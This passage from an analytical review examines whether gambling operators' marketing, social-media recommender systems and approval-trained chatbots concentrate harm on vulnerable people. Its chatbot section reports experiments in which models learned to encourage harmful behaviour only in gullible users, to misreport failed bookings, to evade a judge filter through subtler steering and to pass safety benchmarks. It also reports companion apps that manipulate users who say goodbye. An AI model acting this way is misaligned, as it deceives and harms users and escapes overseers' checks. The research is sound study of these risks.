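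The heaviest losers also did not come overwhelmingly from deprived areas. Among accounts that lost more than £2,000, 24.0% belonged to people in the most deprived fifth of areas, only slightly more than that fifth's 22.6% of all accounts. In gaming, the same fifth held 29.2% of accounts but 22.9% of those that lost more than £5,000. However, the nearly 50,000 customers who spent more than 192 hours gaming in the year tended to live in more deprived areas than other players, and half of them lost more than £3,000. A system tuned for time spent might therefore favour different people from one tuned for large stakes.

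To find out how much money comes from people with gambling problems, many researchers use the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a set of nine questions about experiences such as betting more than one can afford. Scores run from 0 to 27, with 3–7 indicating moderate risk and 8 or more indicating problem gambling. In *Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?*, Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2022) put these questions to people in Britain who bet on sports at least monthly, and asked how much they had spent on each kind of gambling over three months. The table shows how much of the spending came from people who scored 3 or more.

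| Activity | Late 2019 to early 2020: share of gamblers | Share of spending | Late 2020: share of gamblers | Share of spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All gambling | 13.1% | 28.5% | 14.1% | 43.5% |
| Online casino | 34.7% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 89.8% |
| Online slots | 34.2% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| Online sports betting | 14.6% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 40.0% |
| Lotteries | 12.5% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 15.0% |

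The casino result depends partly on very few people. One respondent reported spending at least £100,000, which would be more than 40% of casino spending in the first period. Wardle and colleagues repeated the analysis without such cases and found a broadly similar pattern for casinos. For sports betting, people who scored 3 or more spent less than their share in one period and far more in the other, so neither figure is reliable on its own.

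These shares are rough for other reasons too. People probably reported what they had staked rather than lost, and they often misremember both. The sample came from an online panel of regular sports bettors, so it provides little evidence about people who only play casino games. A score of 3 indicates risk rather than definite harm. The low lottery figures are still a useful comparison, because they show that gambling companies can sell a product without depending heavily on people at risk.

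In a Finnish survey, heavy spending and problem gambling overlapped only partly. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of the research, reports that 2.8% of gamblers in the survey had a gambling problem and supplied 18.8% of spending, while the 4.2% who spent the most supplied half. These heavy spenders included 46% of the people with a gambling problem, but only 29% of the heavy spenders had one. An operator that watched only its biggest customers would therefore miss more than half of the people with a gambling problem. The partial overlap is also a reason not to read "79% of revenue from the top 10%" as "79% of revenue from vulnerable people".

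But low wealth doesn't prevent heavy spending. *Gambling among indebted individuals* examined the bank transactions of about 13,000 people in debt who had gambled in the past year. The median person deposited €2,009 with gambling companies. The top 5% lost an average of €77,422 each and accounted for 54% of all losses. Everyone in the sample was vulnerable in the sense of being in debt, so a ratio that treated indebted people as one group would hide how concentrated the losses were.

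### Does direct marketing cause the losses?

People who gamble heavily receive more promotions, but that doesn't show that promotions make them gamble. Operators may send more offers to customers who already bet a lot, and people who are losing may look for offers. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* (McGrane, Pryce and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that exposure to advertising was generally associated with more gambling. Seven studies suggested a stronger effect among higher-risk gamblers. But most of the evidence was observational, and much relied on people's own reports of how advertising affected them. People with gambling problems may be more strongly influenced, or may just be more aware of the influence.

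Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tested the effect with a randomised experiment in Australia. They recruited about 400 adults from online panels who bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to stop receiving marketing. They randomly assigned roughly 60% to opt out of emails, texts, app notifications and calls from every betting company where they had an account, and to send proof, such as a screenshot of the company's confirmation. The control group kept receiving marketing as usual.

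Both groups then answered a survey every 48 hours for two weeks in August 2023, a busy period for Australian sport. They reported how many bets they had placed, how much they had staked, and whether they had experienced any of ten short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting. The final analysis covered 96 people who had opted out and 131 in the control group. About half of them scored 3 or more on the problem gambling index.

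| Outcome | Control | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Amount staked over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per 48 hours | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The gap in the number of bets narrowed over the fortnight, but the gaps in spending and harm showed no clear change. Both groups still bet most at weekends, which suggests that the messages made people bet more on days when they already tended to bet. If the effect is real, operators' marketing raises betting among people who already have accounts, as well as attracting customers from rivals. Account records can't show this uplift.

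However, the experiment has a serious weakness. The researchers excluded 151 people from the opt-out group because they didn't provide proof, while only 96 provided it and stayed in the analysis. Nobody in the control group had to pass a similar test. People who contacted every operator may have been more organised, or keener to cut down, than those who didn't.

Selection could account for much or all of this result. If opting out had no effect, all 247 people would have averaged 12.5 bets, like the control group. The 96 who stayed averaged 9.6, so the other 151 would have had to average about 14.3. The same calculation for money gives about A$231 for those 151, compared with A$185.50 in the control group. Differences of this size between people who finish a tedious task and people who don't are quite plausible.

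The two groups that remained were similar in age, sex and problem gambling scores, which is some reassurance. But 70% of the control group bet on races at least weekly, compared with 59% of the opt-out group. A more reliable test would follow everyone assigned to opt out, including those who never did, and compare them with the control group. This would preserve the random assignment, although it would probably understate the effect of opting out.

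Rockloff and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Participants knew whether they had opted out, and the task may have prompted them to take a break. They reported their own betting, and the study didn't measure whether they moved to casino games or lotteries. They had agreed in advance to give up marketing, so customers who enjoy the offers might respond differently. The researchers had not registered their analysis beforehand and describe it as exploratory.

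The published results also don't compare people with high and low problem gambling scores. Half the sample was at elevated risk, but the effect might have come mainly from either half or equally from both. The experiment is therefore evidence that marketing may influence regular bettors, but it leaves open whether vulnerable bettors are influenced more.

### What operators do with AI

None of the evidence so far shows how much AI adds. ACMA's *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) collects what companies have said about this. ACMA is Australia's media regulator and also enforces the country's online gambling law. Its report relies on public sources, including investor presentations, interviews and research up to December 2025.

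Operators are fairly open about personalising their services. Sportsbet, which has close to half of Australia's online betting market, uses live customer data to decide which content and odds to show on each person's homepage. Tabcorp, the second largest, uses tools that choose each customer's in-app offers daily, based on their behaviour, interests and the season. Bragg Gaming, a supplier, says its AI goes beyond sorting customers into broad groups and considers a player's mood when making an offer. That claim comes from an executive promoting the product, so it shows what the company wants to sell more reliably than what its system can do.

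Much less is known about how these systems treat vulnerable customers. The companies' public statements don't show whether someone who has just lost heavily gets more offers or more tempting ones, or which outcome the software is designed to maximise. Academics and consumer groups suspect that personalisation encourages harmful gambling, and a former customer of Sky Betting made a similar complaint in a lawsuit in England. ACMA warns that some commentary on the industry's use of AI is speculative and that operators are reluctant to disclose details. It also notes that the same kinds of data can help operators detect customers in difficulty.

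In the British accounts, customers who only bet were worth £135 a year to the seven operators, while customers who both bet and gamed were worth £602. The second group held 25.1% of accounts and supplied 55% of revenue. Operators therefore have a strong reason to offer free slot games to football bettors, and a revenue-maximising system might learn to do so. If the offers worked, they would move people from products with a weak deprivation gradient to products with a stronger one.

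But people who use both products may simply like gambling more, so the £467 difference does not measure the effect of such an offer. Forrest and McHale recommend research into whether moving from betting to gaming increases the risk of harm. An operator could measure the effect of its own offers by withholding them from a random set of customers, and any operator that tests its promotions properly may already have the answer.

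Regulation can also make heavy gamblers less attractive to operators. Between 2017 and March 2023, Britain's Gambling Commission imposed penalties totalling £188 million, typically because operators had failed to check on customers who were losing large amounts. Forrest and McHale cite a 2023 speech in which the regulator said one major operator had cut the share of its income from high-spending customers from 19% to 5% in three years. The largest operators' revenue fell by about 16%, even though the numbers of bets and active accounts rose. The regulator did not say how it defined high spending, and some of these customers may have moved to unlicensed sites. The 2018–19 accounts may therefore overstate how much the big British operators now depend on their heaviest gamblers. It is unclear whether those gamblers now lose less.

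## Do recommender systems show more harmful material to people who are young or unwell?

Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so they gain when people keep watching, and their recommender systems learn what keeps each person watching. What keeps an unwell person watching may also make them worse. Studies of Instagram and TikTok have found that teenagers who feel bad about their bodies, and people with eating disorders, see far more posts about dieting and thinness than other users do. It is less clear how much of this gap comes from the ranking and how much from what these users choose to watch. Most studies compare unwell users with other users, so there is also little evidence on whether harmful material makes up a larger share of teenagers' feeds than of adults' feeds.

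### How a feed learns from watching

In simplified form, a feed ranked by predicted engagement gives each video a score:

score = sum of (weight of each action × predicted chance that the user takes it)

The signals that TikTok's recommender system uses may include watching to the end, liking, commenting and sharing. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) also lists replays, pauses and swipe speed. The research it reviews suggests that the system may respond more to passive signals such as watch time than to deliberate ones such as likes.

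Suppose a recommender system gives a weight of 10 to watching a video to the end and 5 to liking it. It predicts that a teenager has an 80% chance of finishing a sad video and a 2% chance of liking it, so the video scores 8.1. A comedy clip that she has a 40% chance of finishing and a 20% chance of liking scores 5. The system shows her the sad video first, although her chance of liking the comedy clip is ten times as high. The sad video's score is the same whether she would finish it because she enjoys it or because she is too upset to swipe away.

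Her feed can then change quickly, through the same kind of feedback loop as in the earlier advertising example. Suppose, using invented and rounded figures, that she sees 100 videos per session and always finishes 80% of the sad ones and 40% of the rest. The system divides each session between the two kinds in proportion to how many of each she finished in the previous one.

| Session | Sad videos shown | Sad videos finished | Other videos finished |
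|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 38 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 37 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 34 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 57 | 46 | 17 |

She behaves the same way in every session, but by the sixth, most of the videos in her feed are sad. If she then makes an effort and finishes only 20% of the sad videos, their share takes another five sessions to fall back to 4%.

TikTok users may find it harder to clear mental health videos from their feeds than videos about cats or politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American TikTok users. For each video that a user watched or skipped, the Post compared the number of videos about mental health and other topics in the 50 before it and the 50 after. It took an average of 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about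 cats or politics, and 2.2 to undo the effect of one about mental health. If these effects simply add up, a user would have to watch more than about 43% of cat videos for them to become more frequent, but only more than about 31% of mental health videos.

TikTok said the method was incomplete and did not reflect how the system works. The category also includes useful videos. One woman in the article says TikTok led her to a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that changed her life, though she now can't get rid of the ADHD videos.

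### What unwell users see

The best evidence on Instagram comes from its owner, Meta. *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025 carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes an internal study of 1,149 teenagers. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked the teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Posts counted as "eating disorder adjacent" if they prominently displayed certain body parts, contained judgements about body types or showed disordered eating. These made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, and 3.3% of what the others saw. A wider set of sensitive posts, including ones about risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what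 the others saw.

The 223 teenagers were 19% of the sample. If everyone in the sample saw the same number of posts, they saw about 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent ones, an exposure ratio of 2.2.

Meta's researchers warned that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who felt bad were looking for such posts. They also formed the groups by asking teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, so someone who happened to see many of these posts, and felt worse as a result, was more likely to be placed in the group that felt bad. This could produce the gap even if the system never responded to anyone's insecurity. The posts would still have done harm, but the system would not have directed them at people who were already vulnerable.

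*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem because it grouped TikTok users by whether they had an eating disorder. It analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. According to *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a newsletter article on the study, those with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more "toxic" ones, which resemble pro-anorexia material. The second figure is probably so large because healthy users rarely saw toxic videos. The two groups spent about the same time on TikTok, so heavier use doesn't explain the gap.

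### What the companies' documents say about compulsive use

Evidence on young people as a group comes mainly from documents that companies had to hand over in lawsuits. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes material that Kentucky's attorney general had not properly redacted. In a 2019 document, TikTok staff wrote that on most engagement measures, "the younger the user, the better the performance". According to another document, minors lack the "executive function" to control their screen time, while young adults have it. When TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use, teenagers' average daily viewing fell only from 108.5 minutes to 107.

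Teenagers who watch TikTok for longer than adults can see more harmful videos even if their feeds contain the same proportion. Videos last about 30 seconds on average, so a teenager who watches for 108.5 minutes a day sees roughly 217. If 3% were harmful, the teenager would see six or seven harmful videos a day, while an adult who watched for half an hour would see about two.

Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a 2020 Meta project in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say Meta then ended the research and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the results. Meta disputes the allegations and says the method was flawed, as KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reports.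 The participants gave up Facebook entirely for the week, so even if the result is right, it can't show what the ranking contributed or whether unwell people benefited most.

The plaintiffs and attorneys general chose these documents to win cases, and TikTok says Kentucky's complaint quotes misleading passages and outdated material. Lawsuits over teenage addiction have still had large consequences. PBS News reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). ABC News reports that Meta is appealing a Los Angeles jury verdict (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

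### Accounts posing as sad teenagers

Outside researchers can't see a platform's data, but they can open accounts and record what the platform recommends. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three French TikTok accounts with a registered age of 13, watched every video about sadness or mental health twice, and skipped everything else.

- Within five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference, all three accounts had received sad videos.
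- After 15 to 20 minutes, nearly every video concerned mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive.
- Within 45 minutes, two accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts, and within three hours all of them had.

Amnesty acknowledges that no real teenager watches so consistently, so these results show what the system can do rather than what usually happens. In a similar test described in the Kentucky documents, a TikTok employee followed several accounts with names like "sadnotes" and reached a "negative" filter bubble in 20 minutes. That result is less surprising because the employee had chosen to follow accounts that post sad videos.

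Amnesty's second experiment better separates the recommender system's effect from the user's behavior. The researchers had a new account replay part of another account's viewing history, watching the same videos for the same lengths of time. They then waited 30 minutes and collected 201 recommendations without watching or skipping any, so the account's reactions to earlier recommendations could not influence later ones. They did this twice for each of five portions of the history, and also ran accounts that watched only harmless videos.

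When sad videos made up 4.9% of an account's viewing history, almost 13% of TikTok's recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Watching videos about self-harm and suicide also led to more recommendations of such videos, but the effect was weaker. The experiment used only 12 accounts, and between 10% and 15% of the videos they watched never appeared in TikTok's records of their viewing.

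The comparison between 4.9% and 13% is also weak evidence that TikTok amplifies sadness in particular. The original account had skipped everything unrelated to mental health, so almost any personalised feed would have given it more of what it watched. An account interested only in cats might have seen the same increase in cat videos, and the experiment would need such an account for comparison. The Post's analysis made this kind of comparison and found that mental health videos were harder to remove.

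Campaign groups have found similar patterns with eating disorders. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Instagram recommended accounts promoting anorexia to test users who showed an interest in getting thin. Little (2026), in *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, describes one account that received pro-eating-disorder videos even though TikTok had blocked searches for #SkinnyTok. The TikTok example shows that blocking a search term doesn't stop recommendations of related material. Neither test measures how many people receive such recommendations.

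### Do users choose this material?

A person with an eating disorder may look for dieting videos and follow people who post them, and the feed would then reflect the illness. In The Independent's *'Being fed that content messed with my head'*, Ysabel Gerrard, a lecturer in digital media, says that algorithms are only as harmful as people teach them to be, and that platforms should concentrate on removing content that breaks their rules. In a study of 252 female undergraduates, described in the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, women with more disordered eating at the start went on to engage more with videos about restrictive eating over the next nine weeks, which gives some support to Gerrard's first claim.

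Removing banned content would help less than she suggests. Most of the posts in Meta's study did not break Instagram's rules, and Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

Watching a video is also weak evidence of wanting more like it. Banchio and colleagues cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who show that habit and imperfect self-control can explain why people don't fully consider social media's harms when deciding how much to use it. In the 2024 TikTok study, people with eating disorders found it much harder to stop using the app than healthy people did, although they didn't use it more. In an Amnesty-commissioned poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content online, but only one in five said they had succeeded.

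Some people come across harmful videos while looking for help. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined 250 TikTok posts with hashtags about eating disorder recovery and found that half contained elements that could encourage an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons. They also analysed the feeds of 42 people diagnosed with an eating disorder. Those who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos (a correlation of 0.91, or 0.81 after accounting for the total number of videos they saw). Someone who wants to recover may therefore get a similar feed to someone who wants to lose more weight.

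Recovery videos can still have value. Beat, a British eating disorder charity, reports that 77% of respondents felt online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. But not everything in these feeds is something the user asked for.

### Separating choice from amplification

The most direct test would randomly assign people to a feed ranked by engagement or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. The two groups would, on average, be equally unwell and follow similar accounts, so if the first group saw more harmful posts, the ranking would be responsible. Banchio and colleagues cite research by Guess and colleagues (2023), among others, as evidence that personalised feeds can increase engagement while reducing users' welfare. For eating disorders, though, the 2026 review still calls for experiments that more closely resemble real feeds.

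A second approach compares two feeds for the same person. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this on X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared each user's "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the user has chosen, with the "For You" feed, which the algorithm selects. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into the "For You" feed if they conflicted with the user's values than if they matched them.

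The researchers think this happens because people often engage with posts they disagree with, and the system wrongly counts this as interest. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a related project, also found that feeds ranked by users' stated values differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. So the accounts people follow don't fully explain what they see. But these studies concern users in general, and a post that conflicts with someone's values may annoy them without harming them. The same comparison among people with eating disorders would be more informative about harm to vulnerable users.

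Researchers can use counterfactual accounts, like Amnesty's copies, to measure how strongly a recommender system reacts to a given behaviour. They give two accounts identical histories, have them respond differently to one kind of video, and compare what the system shows each one next. Since no human is choosing, the difference must come from the system's response. However, researchers need real users' data to know how often people behave in the way being tested.

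The 2024 TikTok study had data on both the videos users liked and the videos they received, but it did not use random assignment. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than healthy people to "like" dieting videos but much more likely to receive them. If likes fully captured users' preferences, most of that gap would be due to amplification by the system. But these users may also have watched dieting videos for longer, and the system may have responded to that. Most plausibly, people with eating disorders show a real but mixed interest in dieting videos, and the system shows them more than they would deliberately choose.

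### How a small average can hide a large effect

Seeing more harmful material doesn't necessarily make people more ill, and the long-term evidence is weak. A study described in the 2026 review followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no significant effect of TikTok use on body image, or the reverse. In the 2026 study of 42 people with a diagnosis, those who saw more recovery videos had neither better nor worse symptoms. Both studies were too small to rule out moderate effects. In short experiments, young women reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem after watching pro-anorexia or dieting videos, but these experiments don't show whether the harm lasts.

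Larger studies might also find almost no average effect if only a few people are harmed. Suppose that an engagement-ranked feed lowers wellbeing by 20 points out of 100 for 3% of teenagers and has no effect on the rest. The average drop is then 0.6 points. If wellbeing normally has a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment would need about 17,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. An experiment that recruited only from the affected 3% would need fewer than 20 in each group.

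Benefits to some teenagers can completely hide harm to others. If another 12% of teenagers gained 5 points each, perhaps because they found support or a useful diagnosis, the average effect would be zero. A company that tested the feed on everyone and looked only at the average would conclude that the feed was harmless.

The 3% figure in this example is close to one of Meta's estimates. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) cites a plaintiffs' brief claiming that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use among another 55%. According to the brief, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pointed out that 3% of billions of people would still be millions. The figure measures problematic use rather than harm from ranking, and the users it counts may not be the ones who see the most distressing posts.

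Researchers can look for an effect concentrated in one group by planning in advance to compare groups, such as teenagers with and without an eating disorder, and by recruiting enough people from the smaller group. They can't ethically give ill teenagers a more harmful feed, but they could offer half of them a feed without engagement ranking and leave the other half with their existing feed.

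## Do chatbots trained on user approval learn to single out susceptible people?

A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, while a video feed can only choose among existing videos. If a chatbot's training rewards approval, it might learn to tell some people what they want to hear, even when acting on it would hurt them. In simulations, chatbots have learned to single out the few users who reward this. Studies of chatbots in public use have found harm to vulnerable people and some worrying correlations, but haven't shown chatbots singling people out in this way.

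### The 2% experiment

The main evidence comes from the 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, mentioned in the first section. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and gave mostly harmless replies. They then repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot replied to simulated users, whose situations another model had written.
2. A model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
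3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They updated the chatbot to make replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely.

At first, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that they rewarded harmful replies with positive feedback. The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds in four settings:

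- In therapy conversations, it encouraged users to act on urges such as gambling, drug use or violence.
- When users wanted to book a trip or a show and the booking tool failed, it said the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of going.
- When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

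Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the next experiment mixed "gameable" users, who would, with users who would not. The chatbot saw background notes on each person, which implied that gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

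In a version of the experiment where 10% of users were gameable, the researchers tested the trained chatbot on two copies of the same man, who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job because he was so tired. When he was described in the notes as too dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take "a small hit" to get through the week. When he was described as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, it praised him for staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug for work.

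### Why treating users differently earns the most approval

Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and good advice 8. The ratings are invented.

| What the chatbot does | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives everyone good advice | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

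Encouraging harmful behavior in every user would lower a chatbot's average rating, so training on ratings discourages it from treating most users this way. But the chatbot earns the highest average by encouraging only gameable users, who rate encouragement above good advice, and advising everyone else well. If fewer users were gameable, this strategy's advantage over giving everyone good advice would shrink, but it would disappear only if no users were gameable.

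*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) explains why this training method can find the advantage here, even though it is only a tenth of a point. The method uses only the ten best and ten worst of every 160 conversations. About three of the 160 would involve gameable users. In the example, encouraging one of these users earns a 9, which puts the conversation among the ten best, and giving one good advice earns a 4, which puts it among the ten worst. A rare group can therefore supply a large share of the training examples.

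The chatbot also has to recognise gameable users. If it thinks there is a probability p that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more than good advice when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which means when p is above about 55%. If only 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be about 59 times as common among them as among others to raise p that far. A note describing someone as gullible could be that strong, but a message sent at two in the morning almost certainly isn't.

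Williams and colleagues also tested notes that differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called people gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another test, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. A chatbot that identifies gameable users imperfectly can therefore also harm others, even when it would have earned more approval by not doing so.

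However, half the users in these tests were gameable. No test combined faint clues with a very small gameable group, though a real chatbot would probably face both. By the calculation above, singling people out would then be much harder, unless the chatbot could gather evidence over many conversations.

### Why the remedies and benchmarks fell short

The researchers first added ordinary safety training, using examples of good and bad replies from two public datasets. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. A likely reason is that these examples shape a model's general behaviour, while the users' ratings keep rewarding harmful replies to certain people.

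Next, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a stricter five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case, and filtering failed in two ways.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge filtered out most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that remained, and its own replies were then more harmful than those examples. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtler steering. Its input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception. The filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings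 had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Standard benchmarks mostly did not detect the change. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy, one that adds the user's own guess to a quiz question and one that asks for feedback on a poem or argument the user claims to like or have written. A third benchmark tests for toxic language by asking the model to complete sentences. Scores often barely changed, even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

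These benchmarks don't include anyone who relies too heavily on a chatbot and wants permission to gamble, so they don't test how the model has learned to respond to such people. Safety training improved the benchmark scores without fixing the therapy behaviour, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues for testing chatbots on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, which collections of general chats don't capture. A judge model detected the harm in therapy replies when given conversations like those used in training, but outsiders rarely have access to those.

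### Do larger and newer models do the same?

The experiments by Williams and colleagues had no real users, and parts of the set-up were artificial. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting had good experiences after doing the harmful thing. The researchers aimed to show that targeting can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. They also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

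The closest follow-up had mixed results. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half the users were gameable. Their training method compares several replies to the same user, so it can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produces one fairly often. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others.

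In therapy conversations, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but in the advice and politics settings, larger models exploited these users more (0.81 and 0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the advice setting to resemble the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user.

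Larger models seem more careful when their instructions describe a therapist's role and a vulnerable patient. But they also seem better at noticing from someone's tone that the person wants approval, and at exploiting it. The second ability matters more for ordinary chatbots, because their instructions rarely describe the user's weaknesses.

Safety training did protect users in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while some safety-trained models of the same size hardly exploited them. Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would exploit users. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted exploitation well in the advice setting.

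Eshuijs and colleagues also used simulated ratings and older models, and say it is an open question whether the pattern extends to the largest models. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models, and 12 of the 15 used a customer's distress or money trouble to push a business's goal. But those models had instructions to sell and hadn't learned the behaviour from users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

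In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o and soon withdrew it. The episode shows how real users' approval can affect a public chatbot. OpenAI believes that its training changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' votes probably contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the benchmarks in the 2% experiment. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

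This supports part of the mechanism that Williams and colleagues describe, because users' approval probably helped to make a widely used chatbot worse. But it isn't evidence that the chatbot learned to single out susceptible people, since OpenAI didn't report how the model treated different kinds of user, and the flattery seems to have been general. The harm may still have been unequal, because praise is more dangerous to someone considering a rash plan in a crisis than to someone making a minor decision.

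OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory, which carries over information from earlier conversations, sometimes made the sycophancy worse. There is no evidence that GPT-4o used memory to pick out vulnerable people, though memory could provide the kind of background notes that made this possible in the therapy experiment.

Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few services publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their theory, but the cases are few. These services also offer companionship, which may attract more isolated people.

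### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Emotional manipulation at the end of a conversation is a more direct way to keep people using an app. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model chat briefly with six companion apps and then say goodbye. They collected 200 farewell replies from each app and identified six manipulative tactics, including suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

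The replies show that apps use these tactics even after a short, ordinary conversation. The study did not compare lonely users with others, so it can't show that apps reserve the tactics for people who find it hardest to leave. The replies alone also don't show whether the tactics came from training on engagement, a developer's instructions or imitation of human conversation.

Training on approval can have the opposite effect. The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained to earn "Love" reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. It also tended to sign off, probably because users often leave a "Love" reaction as they finish. A company that rewards these reactions may therefore get a chatbot that says goodbye too early. If a company rewards extra messages instead, it has a reason to keep a chatbot that tries to keep people from leaving.

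### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combined an analysis of how people use ChatGPT with a randomised trial. They measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, which includes signs of addiction such as losing control over use. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

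The link between heavy ChatGPT use and dependence is only a correlation, because people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Either may cause the other, or an event such as a breakup may cause both. The link also doesn't show whether ChatGPT replies differently to dependent people.

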